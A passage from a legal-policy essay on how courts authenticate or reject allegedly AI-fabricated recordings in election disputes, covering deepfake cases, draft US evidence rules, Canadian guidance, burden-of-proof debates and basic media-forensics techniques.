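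Kesler's petition adds the opinion of a "board-certified forensic document examiner" that the signature is Dillie's, but it does not name the examiner. If the contest goes to trial, Kesler will have to have the examiner testify, and the judge can ask what they examined. An examiner who saw only a scan could not have studied the pen pressure or ink, so the paper envelope or ballot in Nevada would be better evidence, if officials there have kept it.

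## Have courts already met fabricated recordings, or false claims of fabrication?

Courts have met both, though the reported cases are few and most did not involve elections. These cases are still useful to an election court because they show how judges established what was real and how often they were unable to do so.

### Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield: a synthetic witness

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a California state court. They had no lawyer and asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Their exhibits included videos in which a woman called Geri Haas seemed to speak in their support.

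The judge, Victoria Kolakowski, noticed the problem herself. In her order, which Berman quotes in an article for the electronic-evidence group EDRM, she wrote that in two of the videos the speaker had almost no facial expression, the picture looped, and the mouth did not match the words. Another exhibit appeared to show the real Haas, and when Kolakowski played the three together, the accent, pauses and gestures were nothing alike. At a hearing on 12 June 2025, Maridol Mendones added to the suspicion by saying that some of the witnesses in the exhibits were dead or that she could not reach them.

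On 11 July, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Kolakowski ordered the couple to answer questions under oath and explain why she should not end their case and refer them to the district attorney. Maridol Mendones replied that somebody had used AI in the videos, but blamed Haas for supplying them. Kolakowski did not believe her. One video's metadata listed its source as an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features.

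The phone's age was the weakest of her reasons, because it rules out only Apple's own tools. Anyone can generate a video with another company's software and copy it to an old phone, or type the phone's name into the metadata. The other exhibits showed stronger signs of fabrication. In a picture supposedly from a doorbell camera, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background. The couple said that two screenshots of messages came from different apps, but both had the same menu bar.

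On 9 September she found that the two videos were deepfakes and dismissed the case permanently. She had considered only excluding the fake exhibits, but thought this would be too weak because other fakes might get past her. She rejected a criminal referral as too severe. She also suspected four more exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them.

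Kolakowski took 89 days after the hearing to rule, even though the fake was crude and she had footage of the real person to compare it with. A presidential petition in Kenya could not wait that long. Her remedy, dismissing the lawsuit, would also suit an election court badly. It punishes the people who lied, but voters have an interest in the correct result whatever the petitioner has done. Kenya's judges took the better course in 2022, when they called some of the logs forgeries but still checked the forms and ballots.

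### United States v Hernandez: a false recording and an innocent defendant

In a federal case in western Texas, an informant gave the government false audio-visual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises on changes to the federal rules. Prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no reason, so no judge ruled on whether the recordings were authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing in *United States v Hernandez* on 21 January 2026.

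Nobody has publicly shown that the informant used AI. A judge mentioned the case in response to a survey about deepfakes, but the informant could also have staged or edited the recordings without AI.

The recordings got as far as an indictment partly because a grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side. An election petition is safer in this respect because the other side can answer before judgment, even if it has only four days. But election cases often involve someone in the informant's position, an intermediary who supplies a recording and whom the party offering it has reasons to trust. John Githongo relied on such a source in Kenya, a young man whose identity was obscured, and the other side recognised the logs.

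### Genuine recordings called fake

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v Amyda*, a sexual assault case that the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026. A woman received a video of someone abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that made it and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made, and that the copy was unreliable because AI can now produce convincing fakes.

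The judges upheld the conviction. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, which was enough to support a finding that the video was what prosecutors said it was. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, so the court saw no genuine question about the original.

Recognising details is strong protection against a forger who is a stranger and would not know the room or the tattoo, but weaker protection against an insider with a few photographs. In an election dispute, the likely forger is a rival who knows the building, the staff and the names of the polling stations. If a clerk said that the returning officer's clip must be real because the speaker named the right stations, the judge should ask who else knew those names.

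In the Ontario case *R v Medow* (2025), the defendant faced charges that included impersonating an officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and the camera in his car had both recorded the encounter. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) reports that the defendant suggested the footage was altered or even a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

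*Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) describes how Justice Brock Jones accepted the spread of realistic deepfakes as common knowledge that needed no proof, but declined to infer that anyone had altered the video before him to incriminate the defendant. He also warned that courts must not let hearings on whether digital evidence is authentic become "meaningless" as fakes improve. There were two recordings, and a forger would have had to change both so that they still agreed. That made forgery harder, but the police held both files, so the safeguard was weaker than if a passer-by had made one of the recordings.

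American judges had begun to reject unsupported suggestions of fakery before AI made them easier to believe. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites two examples. In *United States v Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld a ruling that a defendant could not show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In *Lee v City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

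A document made with AI is not always false. Merminod and colleagues report that in *Breton v Ministry of Health and Social Services* (2025), Quebec's information-access tribunal admitted some AI-generated documents, partly because there were enough source documents to corroborate them. The tribunal worked under the flexible evidence rules of administrative law, but a court could likewise check an AI-generated summary of result forms against the forms themselves.

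### How hard is it to prove a fake?

If a bare allegation is not enough, the party who suspects a fake has to find evidence, which can be difficult even for the state. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole of two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes, according to Martin in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. It was the state's first prosecution for that offence. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, identifies the problem as proving that content is AI-generated when it looks almost the same as the real thing.

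Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show whether this decided the case. It also does not establish that the material was genuine, because the jury needed only a reasonable doubt about the origin of the content or some other part of the charge. India applies the same standard to corrupt-practice charges, so a winner who offered a fabricated clip in defence could benefit from a similar doubt.

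Before Cole's acquittal, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant who had sent thousands of voters a robocall in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice two days before the state's 2024 presidential primary. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted arranging the call but was cleared of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Because he admitted it, nobody needed to prove that the voice was synthetic.

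Sometimes a challenge to a recording fails only because it is late. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v Cyrulnik*, a commercial case in New York, one side claimed that AI had generated or manipulated a video and hired an expert to support this. The expert's report missed the deadline, so the 2023 order offers little guidance on the claim's merits. If a lawsuit that began in 2021 left too little time for an expert in 2023, an election petition often will too.

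### Photographs, secret recordings and the Romanian annulment

Kenya's 2022 petitions remain the clearest example of an election court catching fabricated digital records, and there is no sign that the forgers needed AI. Elsewhere, election courts have mostly dealt with manipulated media in complaints about campaigning.

In 2019 Farouk Muhammad, a defeated candidate for Indonesia's regional senate, complained to the Constitutional Court about the ballot photograph of Evi Apita Maya, who had won the most votes in West Nusa Tenggara province. He said she had edited it so heavily that it misled voters. The court rejected the petition that August. The judges thought he should have objected earlier, when election officials were settling the list of candidates, and that he had not shown that the picture won her votes. The dispute was about how much a candidate may retouch a portrait and whether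 the retouching affected the vote, not about whether the picture was false evidence of an event.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigning in February 2024, with loss of candidacy or office as a possible penalty. A judge applying the ban has to decide whether a clip is synthetic, much as an election court would with a disputed exhibit. For leaked audio, the more important decision is the Supreme Court's April 2024 ruling that a secret recording of a private conversation is unlawful evidence in election cases unless a judge authorised it, even if one of the speakers made it. Recordings of events in public places with no control on entry are exempt. A Brazilian court would therefore probably exclude the returning officer's clip without asking whether the voice was real. The rule keeps out many fakes, but it also excludes genuine proof of orders that people give only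 in private.

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further than any of these, without testing any exhibits. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, led the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The judges ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. Officials reported about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts and more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election computers. They also wrote that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

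On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after voting abroad had begun, the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. It relied on undeclared funding and on campaigning that had used digital technology and AI without transparency. It did not find that officials had miscounted votes or identify any particular video as a fabrication.

No petitioner had filed the notes as exhibits, no opposing expert had examined the account data behind them, and Georgescu had no hearing to contest them. Two weeks after the ruling, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, which Iohannis had once led. The party said that the campaign had been meant to carry a different message. Even if that explanation is right, the report complicates the account on which the court acted, and a litigant with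 access to the evidence might have raised the funding before the ruling.

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published an urgent report on when courts may annul elections. The commission did not judge the facts of the Romanian case, but its standards amount to a criticism of how the court proceeded. It wrote that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, and should use such intelligence only as context, because outsiders cannot verify it. It also wrote that the court should identify the breaches and the evidence precisely, and hear the parties concerned.

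The Romanian judges could point out that the notes were public when they ruled, but Iohannis had released the services' conclusions without the data needed to check them. Time pressure is a better defence, since waiting until after the run-off might have meant removing a president-elect. But the majority of Kenya's Supreme Court worked under similar pressure in 2017 and still heard both sides' evidence before it annulled the election. By not doing the same, the Romanian court gave up a way to discover its own mistakes.

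### Does crying "fake" work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain by falsely calling a true story fake. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults accounts of real scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had written for the politicians. Some responses suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

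Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, they also did better than apologising or staying silent. Denials worked when participants read about the scandal in text, but largely failed when they saw video of it. In one experiment, a fact-check could cancel the gain in support. The denials did not reduce trust in the media in general.

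The contrast between text and video suggests that a false denial works best against evidence such as screenshots and reported conversations. Leaked audio, the hardest evidence for an election court, falls somewhere between the two, but the comparison doesn't show where. The video result dates from 2023 or earlier, when convincing synthetic video was rarer, and people who have since seen many fakes may more readily accept a claim that a video is AI-generated.

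Winning voters' support is also different from persuading a judge. A politician can tell a television audience that a clip is fake without penalty, but in a Kenyan petition the same denial has to go into a sworn affidavit, and the judges can ask for the phone. The experiments are better evidence of why losing parties and accused officials will claim that a recording is fake than of how often courts will believe them. An official who expects to lose in court may still gain by making the claim in public.

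### Are there few cases because fakes are rare?

Only 15 of the 929 American federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey had seen a recording challenged as a deepfake. In Canada, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) found no reported civil ruling on the attempted use of deepfake evidence. Most of the cases Canadian lawyers had seen were criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fake.

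These figures count objections. A party who claims a recording is fake must do so in court, and the judge's answer may appear in a published ruling. A successful fake draws no objection, or one that fails, and stays in the file as an ordinary exhibit. False denials will therefore outnumber fabrications in the law reports even if the two are equally common. Emily Hazlett, one of the lawyers Mach interviewed, called the shortage of cases "false comfort" for this reason.

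Detected fakes are also a poor guide to undetected ones. Kolakowski caught the one in her case because the speaker looked robotic. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (July 2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, says fakes are now good enough to evade those tools. A judge without tools will do no better by watching closely.

There are also reasons to think fabrication is still uncommon, at least in large election cases. The other side is usually well funded and has a strong motive to look for fakes, and lying under oath can end a career. People can also mislead without fabricating anything, as Rudy Giuliani's team did by falsely describing a genuine video. But these reasons are weaker in a local contest with one lawyer on each side and a few days to answer, where a fabricated screenshot might decide the case without attracting attention.

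The known cases therefore give a minimum count but not a rate. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to compare a random sample of unchallenged recordings with the original devices or with other people's records of the same events. No court system is known to have tried this, and nobody will be able to where officials delete the originals within weeks, as officials in India may do with polling-station video.

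## Who should have to prove that a recording is real or fake?

Judges rejected most of the claims of fakery described above because the person making the claim had no evidence for it. A dispute is harder to decide when both sides have some evidence but neither side's is conclusive. The rules about who has to prove what then determine which side loses the point.

A legal system can require very little proof from the party offering a recording, or it can make that party prove that every recording is genuine. It can also require more proof only if the opponent gives a reason for doubt, or let the judge decide in each case which party is better placed to produce the proof.

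### The ordinary threshold

Most American courts require very little proof from the party offering a recording. Under Rule 901(a), a judge admits a recording if a reasonable person could find it genuine, even when the other side has evidence that it is fake.

In 2026 a federal court in Virginia applied this test to evidence much like the returning officer's clip. The parties in *Burnley v Valentin* disputed whether the voice in a recorded phone call was the defendant's or a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording as authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticised the ruling in a memorandum to the committee because a deepfake can fool even people who know the voice.

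New York's highest court seems to have gone much further the other way when it excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the dissent objected that the majority was making proponents prove in every case that a video is not a deepfake. Such a rule would be harsh in an election petition, because a court might exclude a candidate's genuine phone footage if the person who filmed it could not be found within a week, even though nobody had pointed to anything wrong with it.

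### Proposals for a second step

Several American proposals fall between these positions. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, drafted an early version of a new Rule 901(c). Under this version, the opponent had to show that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The court could then admit the item only if the proponent showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. Oddly, a judge who had already found that the item was probably fake would still have to weigh its value as proof.

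Their revised draft required the opponent to show only that a jury could reasonably find fabrication. That made better sense of the second step, but the weighing exercise still confused how damaging a recording is with whether it is real. A clip of an official ordering fraud does great damage whether it is real or not, so a judge cannot use the amount of damage to decide whether the clip is real.

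Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed in 2023 that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, and that the jury should have to accept that decision. Lawyers could then no longer encourage jurors to distrust every video. Her proposal would change little in Arizona election contests or Kenyan presidential petitions, which have no jury.

The committee borrowed from both. Its draft of May 2026, printed in Furman's report, has five parts:

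1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Without that, the court does not look into the claim.
2. If the opponent presents such evidence, the court may admit the item only if the proponent shows the judge that it is "more likely than not authentic".
3. Both steps apply to items that a party authenticates under Rule 901 and to those that need no witness under Rule 902, which include certified server logs.
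4. The challenger must give the other parties reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.
5. Generative AI means a computer system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content, such as images, video, audio or text.

(A summary elsewhere in the report gives the second step to the opponent. This is a slip, since the rule's text and its explanatory note both give it to the proponent.)

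Unlike Delfino's version, the draft would let the losing side keep arguing to the jury that an admitted item is fake. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, compared this to a disputed confession. Even after a judge admits one, the defendant can still tell the jury that the police forced it.

The draft would change the outcome only when a reasonable person could believe an item is genuine but the judge thinks it probably isn't. Suppose a judge thinks such a clip has a 40% chance of being genuine. The ordinary test lets it in, but under the draft the judge must keep it out once the opponent has met the first step. A clip that the judge thinks is 60% likely to be genuine gets in either way. In an election contest, the 40% clip could not prove a serious charge by itself, because Arizona requires each element to be highly probable, and Kenya and India require even stronger proof of criminal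 conduct. But it could add to a case built from several independent pieces of evidence, and the draft would prevent that.

The draft rule covers only fakes made with generative AI, which makes it a poor fit for election cases. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises this one, asked why a rule should treat such fakes differently from other forgeries. Capra answered that they are much easier to make and harder to detect, and that a wider rule would disturb settled law, for example on social media evidence. But a challenger often cannot know which tool a forger used. The false server logs in Kenya's 2022 case seem to have been made by typing data into a screenshot. An opponent with good evidence of that could not have used the draft rule, even though equally good evidence that AI had written the logs would have been enough.

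A companion draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output. If a campaign worker ran the returning officer's clip through a detection program and offered the result without calling an expert, it is unclear whether Rule 702's tests for expert evidence would apply. Rule 707 would apply those tests to the result, and the May redraft would ordinarily require the party to call an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies that show a low error rate. Of 59 written public comments on the earlier version, three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

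Rule 707 would not necessarily stop a judge from looking at the printout when deciding whether to admit the clip, because most rules of evidence do not bind judges on such preliminary questions. In a contest without a jury, the same judge would then decide the facts.

### What judges would ask for

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen had faced a deepfake challenge, ten of them only once.

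Judges who had met such challenges did not agree on how to handle them. Eight said they had required the challenger to show something before they looked further, and nine said they had not. (These 17 include two judges who had skipped the question about whether they had met a challenge.) Judges without experience were more confident. Of the 905 who answered, 745 said they would require an initial showing, and 679 described what it would be, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports:

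| What the judge would want first | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence from the challenger, such as an affidavit | 283 | 42% |
| An argument giving a reason for suspicion | 240 | 35% |
| Expert evidence from the challenger | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony from the challenger | 17 | 3% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 26 | 4% |
| It would depend on the case | 41 | 6% |
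| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| Other answers | 14 | 2% |

The researchers counted each answer by the least the judge would accept, so more than a third would look into a claim of fakery on a good argument alone. The draft Rule 901(c) would not allow this, so for those judges it would make a challenge harder to start but more effective once started. Very few judges would insist on an expert, which matters for petitioners who cannot afford one. But the question was hypothetical, and a judge faced with a polished video might want more.

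The two groups also differed on whether the rules need changing. Among judges who had never dealt with a deepfake challenge, 55% of those who answered wanted an amendment, compared with five of the 15 who had dealt with one. Fifteen judges are too few to prove much, but they do not seem to have found the existing rules unworkable.

### Why the American committee waited

The committee decided in 2025 to keep a deepfake rule ready without publishing it, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. At its meeting on 7 May 2026, its members disagreed about whether to go further. The committee's main reason for waiting was that courts had seen few deepfake disputes, which the survey confirmed.

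Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Department of Justice, thought the existing rules were adequate. She expected the draft to encourage claims of fakery, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. Other members pointed out that judges have long dealt with forged documents, and that offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime. The threat of prosecution deters less in election cases than it might seem, because the candidate who offers a leaked clip may sincerely believe it is real, and the forger never has to appear in court.

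Shapiro also asked how anyone could meet the first step if nobody can detect a good deepfake. Capra conceded the difficulty but thought other signs could be enough, such as the device an item came from or its place among genuine items. Examining the file's history rather than the picture is sensible, but it works only if the challenger can find out that history.

Capra argued that action was needed because the present test is too weak to deal with a credible challenge. If the opponent has real evidence of fabrication, the proponent can still call a witness who recognises the people in the video, and the judge must then let the jury see it. He also warned that even a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028.

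The committee chose instead to hold a small conference of technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, submitted for that event by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the conference's purpose as deciding whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to word them. That October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell which recordings are genuine.

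The warnings do not seem to have sped up the committee's work. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a project delayed by concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. If the committee published a draft in the summer of 2027, the same timetable would put the rule into effect in December 2029 at the earliest, a year after the next presidential election. State courts, which hear most election contests, would then have to decide whether to adopt a similar one.

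### Canada's guidance and Ontario's draft

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federal judiciary, has tried to answer this question without a new rule. On 20 October 2026 it released guidance on digital media evidence that includes checklists for judges (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance is not binding. It explains how the existing law of evidence applies now that convincing fakes are cheap to make, according to Lee (2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

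Under the guidance, as in *R v Medow*, a party who calls an item fake needs evidence. Examples include unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original, or a possible motive for fabrication, all of which a careful lawyer could find without a laboratory. The guidance treats the output of deepfake detectors only as an aid.

It also advises judges to ask who is vouching for the recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that they have a file. If nobody can say more, the court may still admit the recording, but could justifiably give it less weight and look more closely at where it came from. A judge who followed this advice would probably discount the returning officer's clip heavily, even without proof that it was fake.

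Ontario is going further by preparing rules for civil cases. Its draft would presume material inadmissible if a court finds it is undisclosed AI-generated content. For disclosed AI evidence, a judge could demand details of the system, its inputs and its reliability. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the rules committee had submitted an amended version to the province's attorney general, and that the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November 2026.

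The presumption applies only after the court has found that the material is AI-generated, which is usually the whole dispute. The draft, as Wilbur describes it, does not settle which side must produce the evidence for that finding.

### The returning officer's clip under three sets of rules

In the 40-second clip, a voice like the returning officer's tells staff to change the figures on the forms. Suppose that the losing candidate finds a former colleague who recognises the voice, that the officer swears an affidavit denying having said this, and that nobody has any further evidence. The paper forms match the ballots, but that does not settle whether the clip is real, because the staff might have ignored the order.

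Under the ordinary Rule 901, the colleague's evidence is enough for the judge to admit the clip, as it was in *Burnley v Valentin*. The officer's denial affects only how much weight the clip gets. In an Arizona contest, the judge would then have to weigh one voice identification against one sworn denial, and could hardly find it highly probable that the officer gave the order.

Under draft Rule 901(c), the outcome depends on whether the officer's affidavit meets the first step. At the May meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might meet it fairly easily, perhaps by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient, and that simply claiming a deepfake would not be enough. The officer knows better than anyone whether they spoke the words, so a reasonable person could believe the affidavit. But a strict judge could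 reply that the affidavit is evidence only that the officer did not speak, not that generative AI made the voice, since an impersonator might have recorded it.

If the affidavit is enough, the candidate must show that the clip is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's recognition will not ordinarily show this, so without the phone or the person who made the recording, the judge would exclude the clip. A guilty officer could therefore get a genuine clip excluded by swearing a false affidavit, with little risk of a perjury prosecution if the original recording never surfaces. The liar's dividend would then include keeping genuine evidence out of court. If the affidavit is not enough, the judge admits the clip and the case ends as it would under the ordinary rule.

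Kenya's Supreme Court has no special procedure for a recording that someone calls fake. The candidate would need a certificate for the clip, and the court would then ask whether the candidate's evidence as a whole was strong enough to shift the evidential burden. A clip from an unknown source and one voice identification probably would not be enough, since in 2022 the judges gave no weight to material from a hidden informant. If a clerk swore that they heard the order to falsify result forms, the burden could well shift, and an officer who only denied giving it might lose the point. But giving that order would be a crime, so the candidate would still have to prove that allegation beyond reasonable doubt.

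If neither side can prove whether the clip is real, the candidate loses under all three regimes, because the petitioner always bears the legal burden. The regimes differ in whether the clip stays in the case, where later evidence might support it, and in whether the officer ever has to give an explanation.

The petitioner is also likely to lose when the election commission produces the recording. Suppose the commission offers a video of an orderly count and the petitioner says that AI made it. Any polling official who was in the room can authenticate the video, and the petitioner must then find evidence of fabrication or leave it unanswered. Uncertainty about recordings therefore tends to favour the declared winner, whichever side produced them. This is defensible, because an unproved allegation should not overturn voters' choices, but it makes the cost of a challenge and access to the originals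 more important.

### Who can afford the first step?

A rule that requires evidence before any inquiry could leave a petitioner who cannot afford an expert with no way to challenge a well-made fake. Free software does not yet solve the problem. Grossman, who helped write the early drafts of Rule 901(c), now co-directs a Canadian project to build an open-source detection tool for courts. The tool runs several algorithms and takes a vote among their results on whether an item is AI-generated. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that both times Grossman tried it on real cases, the algorithms' results conflicted too much to be useful.

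The objection is weaker if the first step does not require technical proof. The survey suggests that most American judges would accept an affidavit or a well-founded argument, and the evidence in the Canadian examples takes little effort to find. A petitioner can swear that the person in a clip was not in that town that day, or that the clock on the wall does not match the hour claimed. The Kenyan party agent gave better evidence in 2022 than most experts could, just by finding and producing a matching paper copy of a form.

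Cheap evidence has the opposite weakness, since a wealthy respondent can produce it too. If an affidavit is enough to start an inquiry, a candidate with many lawyers could challenge dozens of genuine recordings in the first two days and exhaust a poor opponent who must defend each one. In a fourteen-day petition, the delay alone might decide the case. A court could limit this by requiring the challenger to identify a specific fault in each disputed item, and by ordering costs against a party whose challenge had no basis.

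### When a public body holds the only original

Capra and the Canadian guidance rely on clues such as missing originals and gaps in a file's history. These are easiest to find for someone who can examine the device, which in election cases is often the election commission. A petitioner may suspect that a log or camera recording is false but have no access to the evidence that would show it.

American courts have not always helped challengers in this position. In *United States v Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or made with AI and asked to inspect the original capture equipment. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could put his doubts to the jury. Capra thought this a poor result, since a rule like 901(c) is meant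 to keep unsupported allegations away from juries. It was also poor for the defendant, who could argue that the recordings were false but could not look for proof. The committee's papers describe a similar imbalance in a civil case in which Caesars supplied a forensic analyst's report on its own surveillance footage. The plaintiff had only his belief that someone had altered the footage, and he lost on that issue.

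Neither challenger had shown any reason for suspicion, and a court cannot open a police or casino system to everyone who asks. But the draft Rule 901(c) does not deal with a challenger who has a reason for suspicion and needs to examine the device to take the challenge further. A judge could order access first and rule on the first step afterwards. If the device's holder defied the order, the judge could draw an adverse inference, as the majority of Kenya's Supreme Court did in 2017.

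Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 allows a judge to shift the burden of proof when proof would be impossible or excessively difficult for one party, or when the other could obtain it more easily. The judge must give reasons and let the party who receives the burden try to meet it, and cannot shift the burden if that party would also find it impossible or excessively difficult to meet. The electoral court's rules for the 2026 campaign give judges a similar power in complaints about manipulated campaign content.

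The ban on impossible burdens separates the two kinds of disputed item well. An election commission can prove that a server log is genuine by opening the server to inspection, so a judge could fairly give it that burden. A returning officer has no comparable way to prove that they never spoke forty seconds of words on an unknown occasion. If a court moved the burden to the officer, anybody with a voice-cloning program could leave an honest official facing an accusation they could not disprove.

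### The presumption that computers work

Some legal systems make it even harder to challenge a public body's digital records by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. England is the best-known example. Until 2000, prosecutors there who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, which thought it burdensome and considered the courts' old presumption that machines work properly to be enough.

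The Post Office was then prosecuting hundreds of branch managers for theft, fraud and false accounting because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. A manager who blamed Horizon had to point to a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

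In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It asked how courts should treat evidence produced by software, and proposed to exclude material that a device simply captures, such as digital photographs and text messages. The distinction makes some sense, because the Post Office's Horizon system calculated its balances, while a camera only records. But an AI-made photograph is also produced by software, though not by the phone that stores it. The review also covers only criminal proceedings, and an English election petition is a civil case.

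An election results system shares the features of Horizon that caused the injustice. A public body and its contractor run it, outsiders cannot inspect it, and only the operators can see its faults. If a petitioner had to find a fault before the court would question the system's records, they would be in the same position as the branch managers, with a week to find it. Where officials have kept signed forms and ballots, the court may not need to presume that the system worked, because it can check the machine's total against the paper, as Kenya's judges did in 2022. Where no paper exists, the body that runs the system should have to show that it worked, because nobody else can.

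### Recordings against official records

A demanding test for recordings alone would favour whoever controls the official records. Forms, logs and certified totals come from the election authority, and courts, including Arizona's, tend to presume that officials do their work properly. Evidence that officials broke the rules usually comes from outsiders with phones, or from staff who leak files and want to stay anonymous. If a court required strict proof for a leaked file but little for an official log, an official who falsified the log would benefit both from the court's trust in it and from the difficulty of proving the leak genuine.

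Some difference in treatment is fair. An anonymous clip should carry less weight than a log or a form, whether or not a rule requires it, because a log or a form has a known source and somebody can answer questions about it under oath.

The draft American rule avoids the worst imbalance because it also applies to certified records under Rule 902. If a petitioner had evidence that AI had generated a certified server log, the election authority would have to prove that the log was more likely than not genuine. But the authority would hold most of what a petitioner needs to raise that challenge, so the rule would be fair to petitioners only in courts that order access to that evidence early enough for them to use it.

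## What can a forensic expert tell the court?

If witnesses cannot settle whether a recording is real, the judge will probably turn to an expert in media forensics, the study of how people make and alter recordings and images. These experts can often show that a file did not come straight from the device that supposedly made it, and sometimes that somebody edited it. They can hardly ever prove that a recording is genuine. What they can find also depends heavily on which copy they receive, because messaging apps and re-recording remove most of the traces they look for.

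### What an examiner looks for

Examiners usually start with the file's structure. A phone writes a video as a series of labelled blocks, and their order and contents differ between phone models, apps and software versions. The examiner makes test recordings on the claimed model and compares them with the disputed file. A mismatch shows that the file is not a straight copy from that phone, and the blocks may name the editing program that last saved it. This structure is harder to forge than metadata. But WhatsApp and similar apps normally compress a video again when it is sent, write a new file and drop most of the metadata. The examiner can then say only that the file came from the app. Sending the video as a document attachment usually avoids this.

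Compression also leaves traces in the picture itself. The JPEG format divides a photo into squares of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. Saving the photo again with different settings leaves regular gaps in the rounded values, and a patch pasted in from another photo may show a different pattern from its surroundings. These traces could reveal a changed figure on a scanned result form, but they are much less useful against a form that an AI model generated whole, which has no pasted patch. Heavy compression by a messaging app overwrites most of the earlier pattern.

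If the examiner has the camera, they can run a stronger test using its sensor. The pixels on a sensor differ slightly in how they respond to light, which leaves the same faint noise in every picture. The examiner estimates this pattern from a few dozen test photos and measures how closely the disputed picture matches it. A good match points to one particular camera, not just to the model. A petitioner could try this on an image from one of Kenya's result kits if the election commission handed over the kit, although the kit's conversion of photos to black-and-white PDFs may have removed the noise.

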